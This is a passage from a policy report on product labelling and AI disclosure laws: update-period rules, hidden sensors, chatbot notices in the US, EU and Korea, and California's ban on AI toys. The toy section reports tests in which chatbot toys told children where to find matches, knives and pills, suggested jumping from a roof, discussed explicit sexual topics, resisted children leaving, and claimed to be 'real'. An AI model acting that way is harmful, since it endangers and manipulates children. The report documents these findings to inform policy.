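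Regulation is the most likely explanation, because the advantage appears both in the country with a rule for shops and for the product with its own rule. But this is not an experiment, and Dutch retailers may differ from others in ways besides regulation. Amazon's empty fields also suggest that page design is not the main reason information is missing.

Disclosure increased, but it was not necessarily more accurate. When Vetrivel and colleagues compared sources for the same models, they often found conflicting update periods across shops, makers and the EU database. Shops tended to state shorter periods than makers did, so a buyer could reject a television that would have received updates for long enough.

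The Dutch results also show a weakness in the British approach, which regulates what makers put on their own websites, when many people buy from marketplaces. Which?'s *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech* explains that the British government rejected a proposal to treat marketplaces as distributors, so they have little responsibility for checking what others sell through them. Makers remain responsible, but many are in China and sell through smaller traders, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account.

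### Hidden microphones and cameras

California passed its law on connected televisions in 2015, after news reports about a Samsung privacy policy warning that its televisions could send spoken words to another company. The law prohibits anyone from operating a television's voice recognition feature in the state without prominently informing the user, or whoever sets up the television for them, during the initial setup. It also bans selling recordings that companies collect to improve the feature, or using them for advertising. The state attorney general or a district attorney can seek up to $2,500 for each television sold or leased in knowing violation, but customers cannot sue under this law.

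Unlike the rules on updates, this law requires companies to disclose something an AI component does. Its definition of voice recognition excludes commands that the television neither records nor transmits beyond itself, so it separates on-device from cloud processing much as a privacy-conscious buyer would. But buyers see the notice during setup, too late to affect the purchase.

The California law is also narrow. It applies to televisions with screens larger than 12 inches and excludes set-top boxes, games consoles and smart speakers, which barely existed at the time. It does not cover the picture on the screen, so it would not have required a notice about Vizio's tracking. The manufacturer is liable only for functions the television had when it was first sold. If a later update adds a voice assistant, as happened with Google's alarm hub, the law may not require the manufacturer to announce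 it.

The U.S. Congress' *Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act* would cover many more products and require the notice earlier. Makers of internet-connected consumer products would have to disclose "clearly and conspicuously and prior to purchase" whether a product contains a camera or microphone. The FTC would enforce this like its rules against unfair and deceptive practices, with civil penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation. The agency would also have 180 days to publish guidance, including advice on using pictures or symbols.

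The bill exempts phones, laptops, tablets and anything marketed specifically as a camera, microphone or telecommunications device. It also exempts any device that a consumer "would reasonably expect" to have a microphone or camera. In the House debate (Congressional Record, 2025), supporters talked mostly about refrigerators, stoves and televisions. Russ Fulcher, the bill's sponsor, said that such appliances should not secretly record conversations at home.

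Google's Nest Secure would have needed a notice, since few people in 2017 would have expected an alarm hub to contain a microphone. A Ring doorbell almost certainly would not, because everyone knows a video doorbell has a camera. This exemption makes sense if the only aim is to prevent surprise, but it will probably grow. As more refrigerators have cameras, makers can argue more convincingly that buyers expect them, and the notice could disappear from the products that most often record people.

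The bill might also change less than its supporters hope. Industry sources told the Congressional Budget Office that most makers already disclose cameras and microphones on packaging or in advertising, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Informing Consumers About Smart Devices Act* (2025). Companies have an obvious interest in saying so, and the office reported no count of packages. If the sources are right, the bill would be cheap to comply with and mainly affect companies that leave a sensor out, as Google did.

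The House passed an earlier version of the bill by 406 votes to 12 in February 2023 and the present one by 415 to 9 on 29 April 2025, according to We Vote Project, a site that tracks legislation. The Senate committee approved a matching bill by voice vote in March 2025. The House bill was still on the Senate's calendar in June 2026, according to PolicySoup, another tracking site. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

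The notice requirement covers only devices manufactured more than 180 days after the FTC publishes its guidance, so the first notices could arrive about a year after the bill becomes law. Devices made earlier would never need a notice, even if they were sold later.

### How far American law can compel a label

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies from some laws that force them to speak. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley*, the wireless industry's trade association challenged a 2015 rule in Berkeley, California, that required phone shops to give customers a notice. The notice said that federal guidelines limit exposure to radio waves, that carrying a connected phone in a pocket or bra might expose the user to more than the guidelines allow, and that the manual explained how to use the phone safely.

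The outcome depended largely on which legal test the court applied. Restrictions on commercial speech must usually advance a substantial public interest directly and go no further than necessary. Required disclosures can face an easier test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under that test, the government may compel disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to its purpose and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

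CTIA argued that the easier test applied only to disclosures that prevent deception, and that Berkeley's notice was controversial because it implied that phones were dangerous. In 2017, the federal appeals court for the western states rejected both arguments, holding that protecting health and safety could also justify a disclosure and finding each sentence of the notice true. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented, arguing that ordinary readers would take the whole notice as a warning that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe, which the city had not shown.

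In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled against a California requirement that pregnancy clinics tell patients about state-funded abortions, a subject the Court considered controversial. It then sent the Berkeley case back to the appeals court, which upheld the city's notice again in 2019. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case after that. But Berkeley lost in 2020, when a trial judge ruled that the notice conflicted with federal regulation of phones, as the FCC had told the court.

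A statement that a product contains a microphone, or will receive updates until June 2028, should easily pass the *Zauderer* test because people can check it and it does not imply that the product is bad. "Uses AI to recognise faces" probably passes too, provided that the law defines AI clearly enough for a maker to know when the statement is true. A warning that an AI toy may harm a child's development would be much harder to defend while researchers still disagree about the risk. Friedland's objection also applies, since a label can mislead even if every sentence on it is true.

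Size can be a problem too. In 2019 the same appeals court blocked a San Francisco rule that would have required warnings to fill 20% of many advertisements for sugary drinks, because the city had not shown that the warnings needed to be so large. A small symbol with a QR code would be easier to justify than a panel covering much of a toy's box.

### Which rules would reveal an AI component?

These rules are mostly about subjects other than AI, which the EU's separate AI Act covers more directly. The table shows what a person would learn from each about a model that runs inside a product or on the company's servers.

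| Rule | What it makes visible | Would it reveal an AI component? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | The data a product generates, where it can be stored, and what the service provider will do with it | Only indirectly, for example if a provider lists training speech models as a purpose |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The support end date, security instructions, and the product's intended purpose and essential functions | Only if the AI is part of that purpose or an essential function |
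| UK product security rules | The support period | No |
| Australian smart device rules | The support period | No |
| California's connected television law | The operation of voice recognition | Yes, if speech is recorded or leaves the television; no for image recognition |
| Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act (not in force) | An unexpected camera or microphone | No, only the sensor that might supply it with data |

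## Which laws make a product say that it is an AI?

Most rules on sensors, data and updates would not reveal an AI component. Other laws deal with AI directly. Most of these apply when a person might mistake a machine for a human. The rest apply when a product uses AI, whether or not anyone is fooled, though in practice they cover only certain kinds of AI. No law described below requires a notice on every product that contains a trained model.

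Three devices illustrate the differences: a smart speaker that answers questions with a language model, a camera that recognises faces but doesn't talk, and a refrigerator that recognises the food inside it.

### Laws against passing as human

California passed a narrow law on bots in 2018. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), it applies to anyone who uses a bot in a commercial transaction with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and encourage the deal. Such a person must disclose the bot clearly and conspicuously. The law firm notes that this intent will often be hard to prove. A committee analysis from the California Legislature also describes a bot as an automated account on an online platform, which doesn't seem to cover a smart speaker.

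In Maine, anyone who uses a bot or similar technology to do business with consumers must disclose it if consumers might take it for a human. A plaintiff doesn't have to show that the business intended to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled or harmed. New Jersey requires the disclosure at the start of the interaction, but only in the sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate.

In Utah, a seller that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must say so if the consumer asks, unless it has already made this clear. Members of state-regulated professions must disclose it without being asked at the start of high-risk interactions.

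These laws could apply to a speaker that sells things, such as one that recommends coffee and takes the order. But Maine's law would probably still require nothing, because the owner bought the speaker as a machine and is unlikely to think it human. A courier who hears a voice from a doorbell could more easily be misled, but isn't a consumer doing business through it. The camera and the refrigerator don't converse with anyone, so none of the four laws applies to them.

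American companies must also follow the general ban on deceiving consumers, which the FTC enforces. DLA Piper reads the ban as requiring a company to disclose a chatbot only if the chatbot's presence is unexpected and material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer buys or does.

### Companion chatbots and repeated reminders

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law has applied since 1 January 2026. An operator must give a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is interacting with AI. Operators must also warn all users that companion chatbots may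 not suit some minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

It is uncertain whether SB 243 covers the smart speaker. The law excludes a stand-alone speaker that works as a voice assistant, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says in its summary that such devices are not covered. But another firm, ZwillGen, emphasises that the exclusion applies only if the device "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" and is unlikely to produce responses that stir the user's emotions.

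A speaker that sets timers and plays music meets those conditions, but one that asks a lonely owner about yesterday's conversation may not. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), an analysis of a later bill on toys, states that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, partly because many of them can recall earlier chats and use emotional language. A software update that adds such a model to an existing speaker could therefore bring the speaker under the law.

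New York enacted a companion chatbot law earlier in 2025. California's definition of a companion chatbot is slightly broader, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, because New York's refers to a chatbot's ability to remember a user's history or start conversations unprompted.

Lawmakers in several states want chatbots to repeat the notice during long conversations. The Washington and Oregon entries below come from *AI in Toys* (2026), a summary by The Toy Association, the American toy industry's trade group. Both states' bills had passed the legislature by 24 March 2026 and were awaiting the governor's signature.

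| Law or bill | Notice that the user is talking to an AI | Repeated reminder |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for a known minor | At least every three hours, for known minors |
| California SB 1119, from July 2027 | For every child user, in language a child understands | "Periodically" during long interactions |
| Washington HB 2225 | Yes | Every hour |
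| Oregon SB 1546 | Yes | Every three hours, to take a break |

These intervals make more sense for a teenager typing to a chatbot all evening than for a household speaker. California's three-hour rule covers "continuing" interactions, so a child who talks to the speaker for ten minutes at breakfast and ten at bedtime might never hear a reminder. The operator may also not know that a child is speaking, since the adult who set up the speaker holds the account.

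California's newer law, SB 1119, addresses both problems. The governor signed it on 10 September along with 12 other laws on protecting children online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children. The second option is probably easier for a speaker that a whole family shares.

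SB 1119 also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. With those limits in place, a reminder after three hours would never play, which may be why the law deletes SB 243's special duties for known minors. The section that deletes them sets no start date, and California laws usually take effect on the following 1 January. The replacement notice starts on 1 July 2027, so children may have no guaranteed AI notice for the six months in between.

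### Could federal law override the states?

A federal law can pre-empt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state's statute.

Congress could override state laws, and on 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for the legislation it wants Congress to pass. According to The Toy Association's summary, the framework aims to avoid "a fragmented, state-by-state regulatory landscape" while letting states address local concerns. It also calls for stronger protections for minors interacting with AI. These aims conflict on whether to override state laws that make chatbots identify themselves to children, because such laws protect minors but add to the fragmentation.

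The framework has no legal force, and California kept legislating after it came out. OpenAI supported SB 1119, a state measure on children and chatbots. If Congress acts, laws like that one seem more likely to survive than general bot laws such as Maine's, because protecting minors is one of the framework's stated aims. DLA Piper notes that the FTC's rule against deception would remain whether or not Congress acts.

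### The EU's rule for interactive AI

The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires a company that provides an AI system to design it so that people know they are interacting with AI. This applies even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone and nothing is for sale, but not if the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

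The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as an interaction. Information or actions must pass in both directions, and the system must respond to what the person does, whether that is typing, speaking or acting physically. The guidelines list voice assistants, AI companions and robotic pets as examples. They list recommendation systems and biometric recognition, which identifies people by features such as their faces, as falling outside the rule.

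The speaker therefore needs a notice unless it is obviously an AI, and the guidelines interpret this exception strictly. There must be "almost no doubt left" in an average user's mind, and people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one when they hear it. A robotic voice makes the AI more obvious than a natural one does. Companies also cannot rely on the exception if children or other vulnerable people may use the system and would find the AI less obvious. A speaker with a human-sounding voice in a family kitchen will probably need a notice.

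A refrigerator that warns about old milk would probably count as obvious AI and need no notice, even if it gave the warning aloud, because the guidelines' examples of obvious AI include AI in home appliances that only helps to run the appliance. If the maker added a general assistant that could also discuss homework, the assistant would need the same notice as the speaker.

For voice products, the guidelines suggest a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone is not enough, nor is calling the product an "assistant" or mentioning the AI only in the manual or terms of use. The system must also identify itself when someone asks what it is. One prominent notice before a person's first interaction will usually be enough, but children, elderly people and users of AI companions are likely to need reminders.

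The notice has to reach each new person, including a guest who speaks to the device for the first time. A shared speaker could give the notice at the start of every conversation, but this would soon annoy its owners, and the guidelines warn that people stop noticing repeated notices. It could instead recognise voices and give the notice only to strangers, but then it would have to analyse everyone's voice to disclose that it uses AI.

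AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks for someone, must also disclose whom they are acting for. If Ring's talking doorbell counts as an agent, a European version would have to tell the courier that it is an AI and is speaking for the householder.

Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. They will apply only after formal adoption in all languages, according to the European Commission's covering communication (2026), but the duties in the act don't depend on the guidelines.

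An amendment called the AI Omnibus delayed the part of Article 50 that requires companies to mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, as Faegre Drinker (2026) reported. The delay did not apply to the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI. The mark makes little difference to the speaker's owner because it is inaudible.

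All these notices can come after the purchase, but no later than the first interaction. EU consumer law could require earlier disclosure, because sellers must explain the main characteristics of a product or service before the customer is bound by a contract. Under the guidelines, AI may be one of those characteristics, even when its presence is obvious. The guidelines' examples are services, such as a subscription chatbot or a companion app. The same reasoning might apply to a speaker sold mainly for conversation, but less easily to a refrigerator, which is sold mainly to keep food cold.

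### South Korea's notice on the product

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a company that offers a product or service using generative AI or "high-impact" AI must tell users about the AI in advance. The act also covers foreign companies if their activities affect Korean users. *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a summary by the firm ZwillGen, adds that the duty doesn't apply where the AI is already obvious.

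This law requires a notice based on the kind of AI in the product, whether or not the product converses with the user. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, defines AI to include the electronic implementation of human abilities such as perception and judgment. The face-recognising camera and the food-recognising refrigerator both fit this definition, but the duty to notify users covers only the two narrower categories.

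High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas, such as medical devices, loan decisions and nuclear facilities. The refrigerator is not high-impact. Biometric analysis is listed only for criminal investigations or arrests, so a camera that recognises a family's faces at home is not high-impact either, unless the government adds such uses by decree.

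A company must tell users that its product uses generative AI if a camera writes descriptions of its clips, as Ring's and Google's can, or a refrigerator composes recipes from its contents. No notice is needed when a camera identifies a man by his face, though this is arguably more intrusive than describing a clip as "a man leaves a parcel".

Shin & Kim's summary of the government's guidelines also covers devices without screens. A voice assistant can give its notice by sound or in text before use, and doesn't have to repeat it for each request. A physical product, such as a voice-controlled appliance, should show on its exterior that it runs on AI, which comes closest to a label of all the notices in these laws. Companies generally have easier options, because they can also give advance notice through contracts, terms of use or manuals, according to the law firm BKL.

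The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reports that the Korean government has suspended investigations and fines under the transparency rules for at least a year. Korean companies are therefore unlikely to be investigated or fined for leaving the mark off before late January 2027.

### The three devices compared

The table assumes that the camera and the refrigerator only recognise things and have no conversational assistant.

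| Law or bill | Speaker with a language model | Camera that recognises faces | Refrigerator that recognises food |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2018 bot law | Probably nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Maine | That it is not human, if it does business with consumers and might mislead them | Nothing | Nothing |
| Utah | That a seller is using generative AI, if the buyer asks | Nothing | Nothing |
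| California SB 243 | That it is artificial, if it counts as a companion chatbot and the user is a known minor or likely to be misled | Nothing | Nothing |
| Washington HB 2225 and Oregon SB 1546 | That it is an AI, with reminders, if the bills' definitions cover it | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That it is an AI, aloud, by the first interaction | Nothing when a household uses it to recognise faces | Nothing |
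| South Korea's AI Basic Act | That it uses AI, by sound or text before use and on its exterior | Nothing, unless it also uses generative AI | Nothing, unless it also uses generative AI |

The European and Korean approaches to devices without a screen have different strengths. A guest can see a mark on the exterior before saying anything, even when the speaker is silent. The mark costs almost nothing and doesn't interrupt anyone. But if an update adds a language model to a speaker sold three years ago, the maker cannot add a printed mark to it. The same update can add a spoken notice, which also reaches people who cannot see the device.

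Neither the mark on the speaker nor the spoken notice is designed for shoppers. The box may hide the mark, and the notice plays only when someone uses the product.

### AI that never speaks

Laws about conversational AI don't require household devices to disclose most of the AI they use for perception and prediction. However, Korea's law covers generative features that don't converse, and California's older television law covers some voice recognition. EU data protection law may also require a company to tell people what it does with their personal data.

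The third paragraph of Article 50 is the exception closest to the face-recognising camera. It requires notice when a system uses biometric data, such as people's faces, to infer their emotions or intentions or to sort them into categories such as age groups. A museum that estimates visitors' ages from their faces has to put up a sign at the entrance to the room. The duty falls on the *deployer*, the person or organisation using the system, but the act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it doesn't require a householder to notify visitors that a doorbell estimates their ages.

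A company can be the deployer inside someone's home. The guidelines include the example of a message before a computer game starts, warning players that the game will record their faces to capture their emotions. By the same logic, a television maker that estimated viewers' ages to sell advertising would probably have to tell them, because it chose to use the system and decided its purpose. Ordinary face recognition falls outside this paragraph too, since it identifies a person instead of assigning them to a category.

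There is a good case for not requiring labels on AI that doesn't speak to people. Someone who mistakes an AI voice for a human may trust it too much or tell it things they would not tell a machine, and a notice corrects that mistake. A refrigerator that can distinguish milk from juice doesn't mislead anyone, and its owner would do nothing differently after reading that it contains a trained model.

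A notice required for any use of AI would also appear on almost every product. SB 243 defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. A thermostat that learns when people get up in the morning would meet that definition. If every thermostat, vacuum cleaner and washing machine carried the same AI mark, shoppers would learn to ignore it. On this view, other rules should deal with privacy problems from cameras, because those problems concern the recording and use of data, whatever software the camera runs.

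The weakness of this argument is that deception is not the only reason to tell people about AI. Visitors may want to know that a doorbell has matched their face to a name, even if they never thought the doorbell was human. This reason already underlies parts of Article 50, since the guidelines justify notices about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation by how intrusive those technologies are. Conversation laws also require notices where people need them least. Anyone who asks a speaker a question probably already knows that a machine is answering, while face recognition can run for years without anyone but the owner knowing.

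On balance, the case against universal AI notices is convincing, but it doesn't justify omitting notices for AI that identifies or judges people. A duty to disclose only those functions would exempt refrigerators and thermostats. It would have to fall on someone other than the householder, since few people want regulators checking their front doors. The first paragraph of Article 50 already makes the provider build the notice into the product, and lawmakers could require the same of companies that sell face-recognising cameras for the home.

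## Why did California ban AI toys instead of labelling them?

A 2026 Maryland bill would have required a label on toys that hold conversations with children, along with limits on what the toys could say. The same year, California banned these toys until 2031.

Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, sent a recording of the child's voice to a server, which chose a reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. Mattel withdrew the doll after a backlash over privacy and hacking. Newer talking toys send the child's words to a large language model, which generates a new answer each time, so nobody at the company has read it before the child hears it.

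### What the toys told testers

The tests that California's lawmakers relied on most came from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys, costing $97 to $199, for the group's report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One of them, a robot, couldn't hold an internet connection, so they fully tested only the other three. They asked the toys where to find dangerous household objects, brought up adult subjects in conversations lasting up to an hour, and said they wanted to leave.

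| | Grok, a stuffed rocket (Curio) | Miko 3, a robot with a screen (Miko) | Kumma, a teddy bear (FoloToy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Plastic bags, matches, knives, pills |
| Adult subjects in long conversations | Kept to clear limits | Forgot the conversation after a few prompts at most | Discussed sex in explicit detail |
| When the tester wanted to leave | Sometimes suggested another activity | Sometimes objected, or played a music video | Said goodbye |
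| When it records | Whenever it is on | After a wake phrase, until 10 seconds after the child stops | While someone holds down a button in its paw |

Kumma did worst by a wide margin. After a tester mentioned "kink", it listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In longer conversations, it brought up sexual role play between teachers and students unprompted. The researchers thought a child was unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, but they had not expected the bear to keep introducing new sexual topics.

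Kumma also explained how to light a match. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this answer just after describing the bear as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the testers had switched it to a model from Mistral. Kumma's owner can choose among several models on a website, so two families with the same bear may have toys that behave quite differently. A buyer can learn little about one model from a test of another.

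Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. The group, which reviews media and technology for families, rated 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children. A tester using an eight-year-old's account told Miko 3 about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. Its suggestions included "your roof, or a window". Bondu responded properly to statements about self-harm and flagged them for the parent, but in the next exchange it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals without alerting the parent.

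The testers asked the toys pointed questions as well as playing with them freely, so the 27% doesn't measure how often a child would hear a bad answer in ordinary play. Neither group tested enough products to describe the whole market. But a single dangerous answer could be enough to harm a child, and both groups found such answers in products that families could buy.

### Maryland's label

The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* (2026), or HB 1261, would have required a clear label on every AI toy stating that the toy uses AI, what types of data it collects, and how the maker stores, transmits or uses the child's conversations. Makers could have used a layered label, with everything except the AI statement behind a QR code.

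Parents would also have had access to a public, plain-language safety summary giving the toy's intended age range, its known risks, the results of any testing, and instructions for limiting data collection. To identify the risks, the maker would have had to assess the toy before selling it, every year after that, and after any significant change to its AI features, such as replacing the language model.

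A label would have told parents a lot about how these toys handle data. Murray and colleagues found no information from FoloToy about what Kumma collects or who receives it. Miko's privacy policy allows the company to keep biometric data for up to three years, and Curio names the companies that may receive a child's information only in its fine print. A line on the box would also have told the researchers that Curio's Grok was always listening, which they had not realised until it surprised them by joining a nearby conversation.

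Besides requiring disclosure, HB 1261 prohibited sexual, violent and emotionally manipulative content, the sale of children's data, and advertising a toy as an emotional companion. A review panel in the attorney general's office would have audited toys, and a maker that broke the rules would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 per violation and a mandatory recall.

Yelin, a policy specialist at the University of Maryland, argued at the committee hearing that the combination would give parents and regulators real oversight (*Testimony in Support of HB1261*, 2026). Yelin also backed amendments to replace the content moderation rules with a duty to design toys to reduce foreseeable risks. Under the First Amendment, a state can regulate a product's design more easily than its speech.

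CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, opposed the bill, objecting that its definition of an AI toy could cover common household electronics. This was overstated, since the definition included only products that companies market to children or that children mainly use. But among those products, it covered any that used "adaptive algorithms", so a quiz game that adjusts its difficulty would have carried the same AI statement as Kumma.

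CCIA also warned that publishing test results would expose trade secrets. A maker can report how often its toy gave a dangerous answer without revealing how the filter works, but the bill required the results of "any testing" and did not draw that distinction.

Abrams (2026), an assistant attorney general, told the committee that the consumer protection division lacked the technical expertise for the review panel and that the division's job was to prosecute unfair and deceptive trade practices. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) estimated that the panel would cost about $407,700 in its first year, enough for four staff, including two technologists. The staff would have had to audit toys whose answers change from one conversation to the next.

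Maryland's HB 1261 seems to have died in committee. On 30 June, the day before it was due to take effect, the General Assembly still listed no action after the 3 March hearing.

### California's ban

California's governor signed SB 867 on 10 September 2026. It bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot. The law defines a toy as any physical product that a company makes or markets for children under 16 to play with. It sets no start date, so it should apply from 1 January 2027, and it expires on 1 January 2031. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026).

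People injured by a violation can sue, as they can under SB 243, the state's law on companion chatbots. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew that a toy broke the law, but the final text has no such condition. A shop that stocks a talking toy will have to find out what is inside it, and an accurate label would help with that.

SB 867 also takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, so it covers only toys that can sustain a relationship with the child. In its ordinary mode, Miko 3 immediately forgot a tester's favourite colour, so its maker could argue that it can't sustain a relationship. Yet the robot also said where to find matches. A maker might escape the ban by removing a toy's memory, which would reduce the risk of attachment but wouldn't stop the dangerous answers.

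The ban also doesn't cover toys that families already own, and it doesn't stop a child from talking to a chatbot on a parent's phone.

### Why a label seemed too weak

The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 867 lists the notices that SB 243 already requires and then describes the test results, which suggests that lawmakers thought notices had not dealt with the problem. The analysis does not compare a ban with labelling. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, wanted time to develop safety standards and "transparency requirements", so the bill's supporters may still want labels later.

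A label can't protect a child who doesn't understand it. Common Sense Media states that children aged five and under cannot reliably tell AI from real people. The toys can also undermine their own labels. When a tester worried about using the toy Bondu too much, it replied, "I'm real as your friend". Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay called it "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here" (Michigan Public, 2025). More than 150 experts and organisations endorsed Fairplay's warning against AI toys.

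A label can't list answers that a model has not yet produced. Murray and colleagues got different responses when they repeated the same question, and the Kumma bear usually deflected adult topics in short conversations. A parent who tried the bear for five minutes in a shop could easily have thought it was safe. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

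In 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator banned an earlier toy, the doll My Friend Cayla, as a disguised listening device. Cayla's main hazard was an unsecured Bluetooth connection to a microphone. A notice could have described that accurately because the hardware always worked the same way.

Even after they buy a toy, parents may not find out what it says. Common Sense Media also surveyed parents of children up to age eight. SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* reports a sample of 1,004 in December 2025. Among parents whose children used AI toys, only 4% reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, while 33% were unsure. Common Sense Media contrasts the 4% with its own 27%, but the first is a share of parents and the second a share of outputs. The 33% is more useful here because parents who don't know what a toy has said can't correct a bad purchase.

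Existing labels on these toys are hard to trust. Common Sense Media found that some toys labelled for ages 13 and over were cuddly and colourful, and their advertisements showed children aged three to eight. Such a label may protect the maker more than the child. Senators have also complained, in a letter to the FTC published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), that sellers often promise educational benefits for young children without evidence.

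Toy law also treats labels as an addition to safety requirements. Children's toys in the US may not contain more than 100 parts per million of lead, and a warning label doesn't exempt a toy from that limit. Independent laboratories must test toys for physical hazards. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, quotes Padilla, who wrote SB 867, as wanting to apply "those same standards" to the technology in toys. But no such standards existed for what a toy says.

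### The case against the ban

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) makes the main case against the law. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, also cites the state's existing toy rules but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that those rules set limits on specific hazards and do not prohibit whole categories of product. It also argues that SB 867 gives makers no reason to compete on safety, because the law treats a toy with good filters and parental controls the same as one with none.

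Reason feared that an earlier draft, which covered children under 18, would ban tutoring tools and learning platforms. The final version lowered the age and added the word "physical", which should exclude software, but a tutoring robot that acts as a friend to its pupil might still be illegal.

The foundation also predicted that lawmakers would be no closer to a regulatory framework when the ban ends. SB 867 gives that prediction some support. Padilla described the ban as a pause to get the protections right, but the law doesn't require any agency to write standards, test toys or report to the legislature.

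The federal government is unlikely to act soon. Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026) describes a letter of 13 February from the acting chairman of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the main federal regulator of toys. He wrote that the agency was neither equipped nor authorised to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm. A toy that tells a child where to find matches could lead to a physical injury, which the agency does deal with, but the agency does not consider a child's attachment to a toy part of its job.

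Some toy companies reply that parents already have control. In KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*, Curio said it obtains parental consent before processing any data, keeps transcripts for 90 days and lets parents delete them. Murray and colleagues found Curio's transcripts reasonably accurate and easy to read, so they are a safeguard, but parents can read them only after the conversation. Miko 3 provided no transcripts, and its app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used the toy for over an hour.

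Companies that supply the language models could also refuse to let toymakers use them. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models directly, but it lets other companies build children's products with them if they keep minors safe. A later PIRG report, covered in Futurism's *Model Behavior*, suggested that leading AI companies do little to check how their paying customers use the models.

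The case for a ban is strongest for small children, who can't read a notice or judge an answer. It is weaker for a 14-year-old, who can understand a statement that a toy is an AI and may use general chatbots anyway. Common Sense Media's announcement of its findings advised against AI toys for children aged five and under but recommended "extreme caution" for those aged 6 to 12. SB 867 applies the same ban to all children up to 15. A ban only for young children, with Maryland's label and published tests for older ones, would have matched this evidence better.

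### A ban for the whole country?

A federal bill would go further than California's law. The Office of Congressman Blake Moore's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026) announced the AI Children's Toy Safety Act on 20 April. The bill would ban making, importing, selling or distributing any children's toy or childcare article that contains an AI chatbot. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can sustain a relationship, but Moore's announcement includes no such condition, so removing a toy's memory might not exempt it from the federal ban. Like the bill on hidden cameras and microphones, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

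Regulators could also act against some toys under existing laws. A follow-up PIRG report from December 2025, quoted in The National (2025), called on them to enforce consumer protection and privacy laws. For example, companies must get a parent's consent before collecting a young child's data, but Murray and colleagues could talk to Kumma without FoloToy asking for consent.

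## Do labels change what people buy?

Unlike a ban, a label works only if some shoppers notice it, understand it and choose differently because of it. Current policy depends heavily on shoppers doing so. The FCC expects consumer demand to spread the Cyber Trust Mark, and Britain, which sets no minimum support period, relies on buyers to reject products with short support periods.

In experiments, people usually prefer labelled devices and will pay more for them, often at least a quarter more. There is much less evidence from actual sales. Labels probably change some purchases, but fewer than the experiments suggest.

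### Asking, choosing and paying

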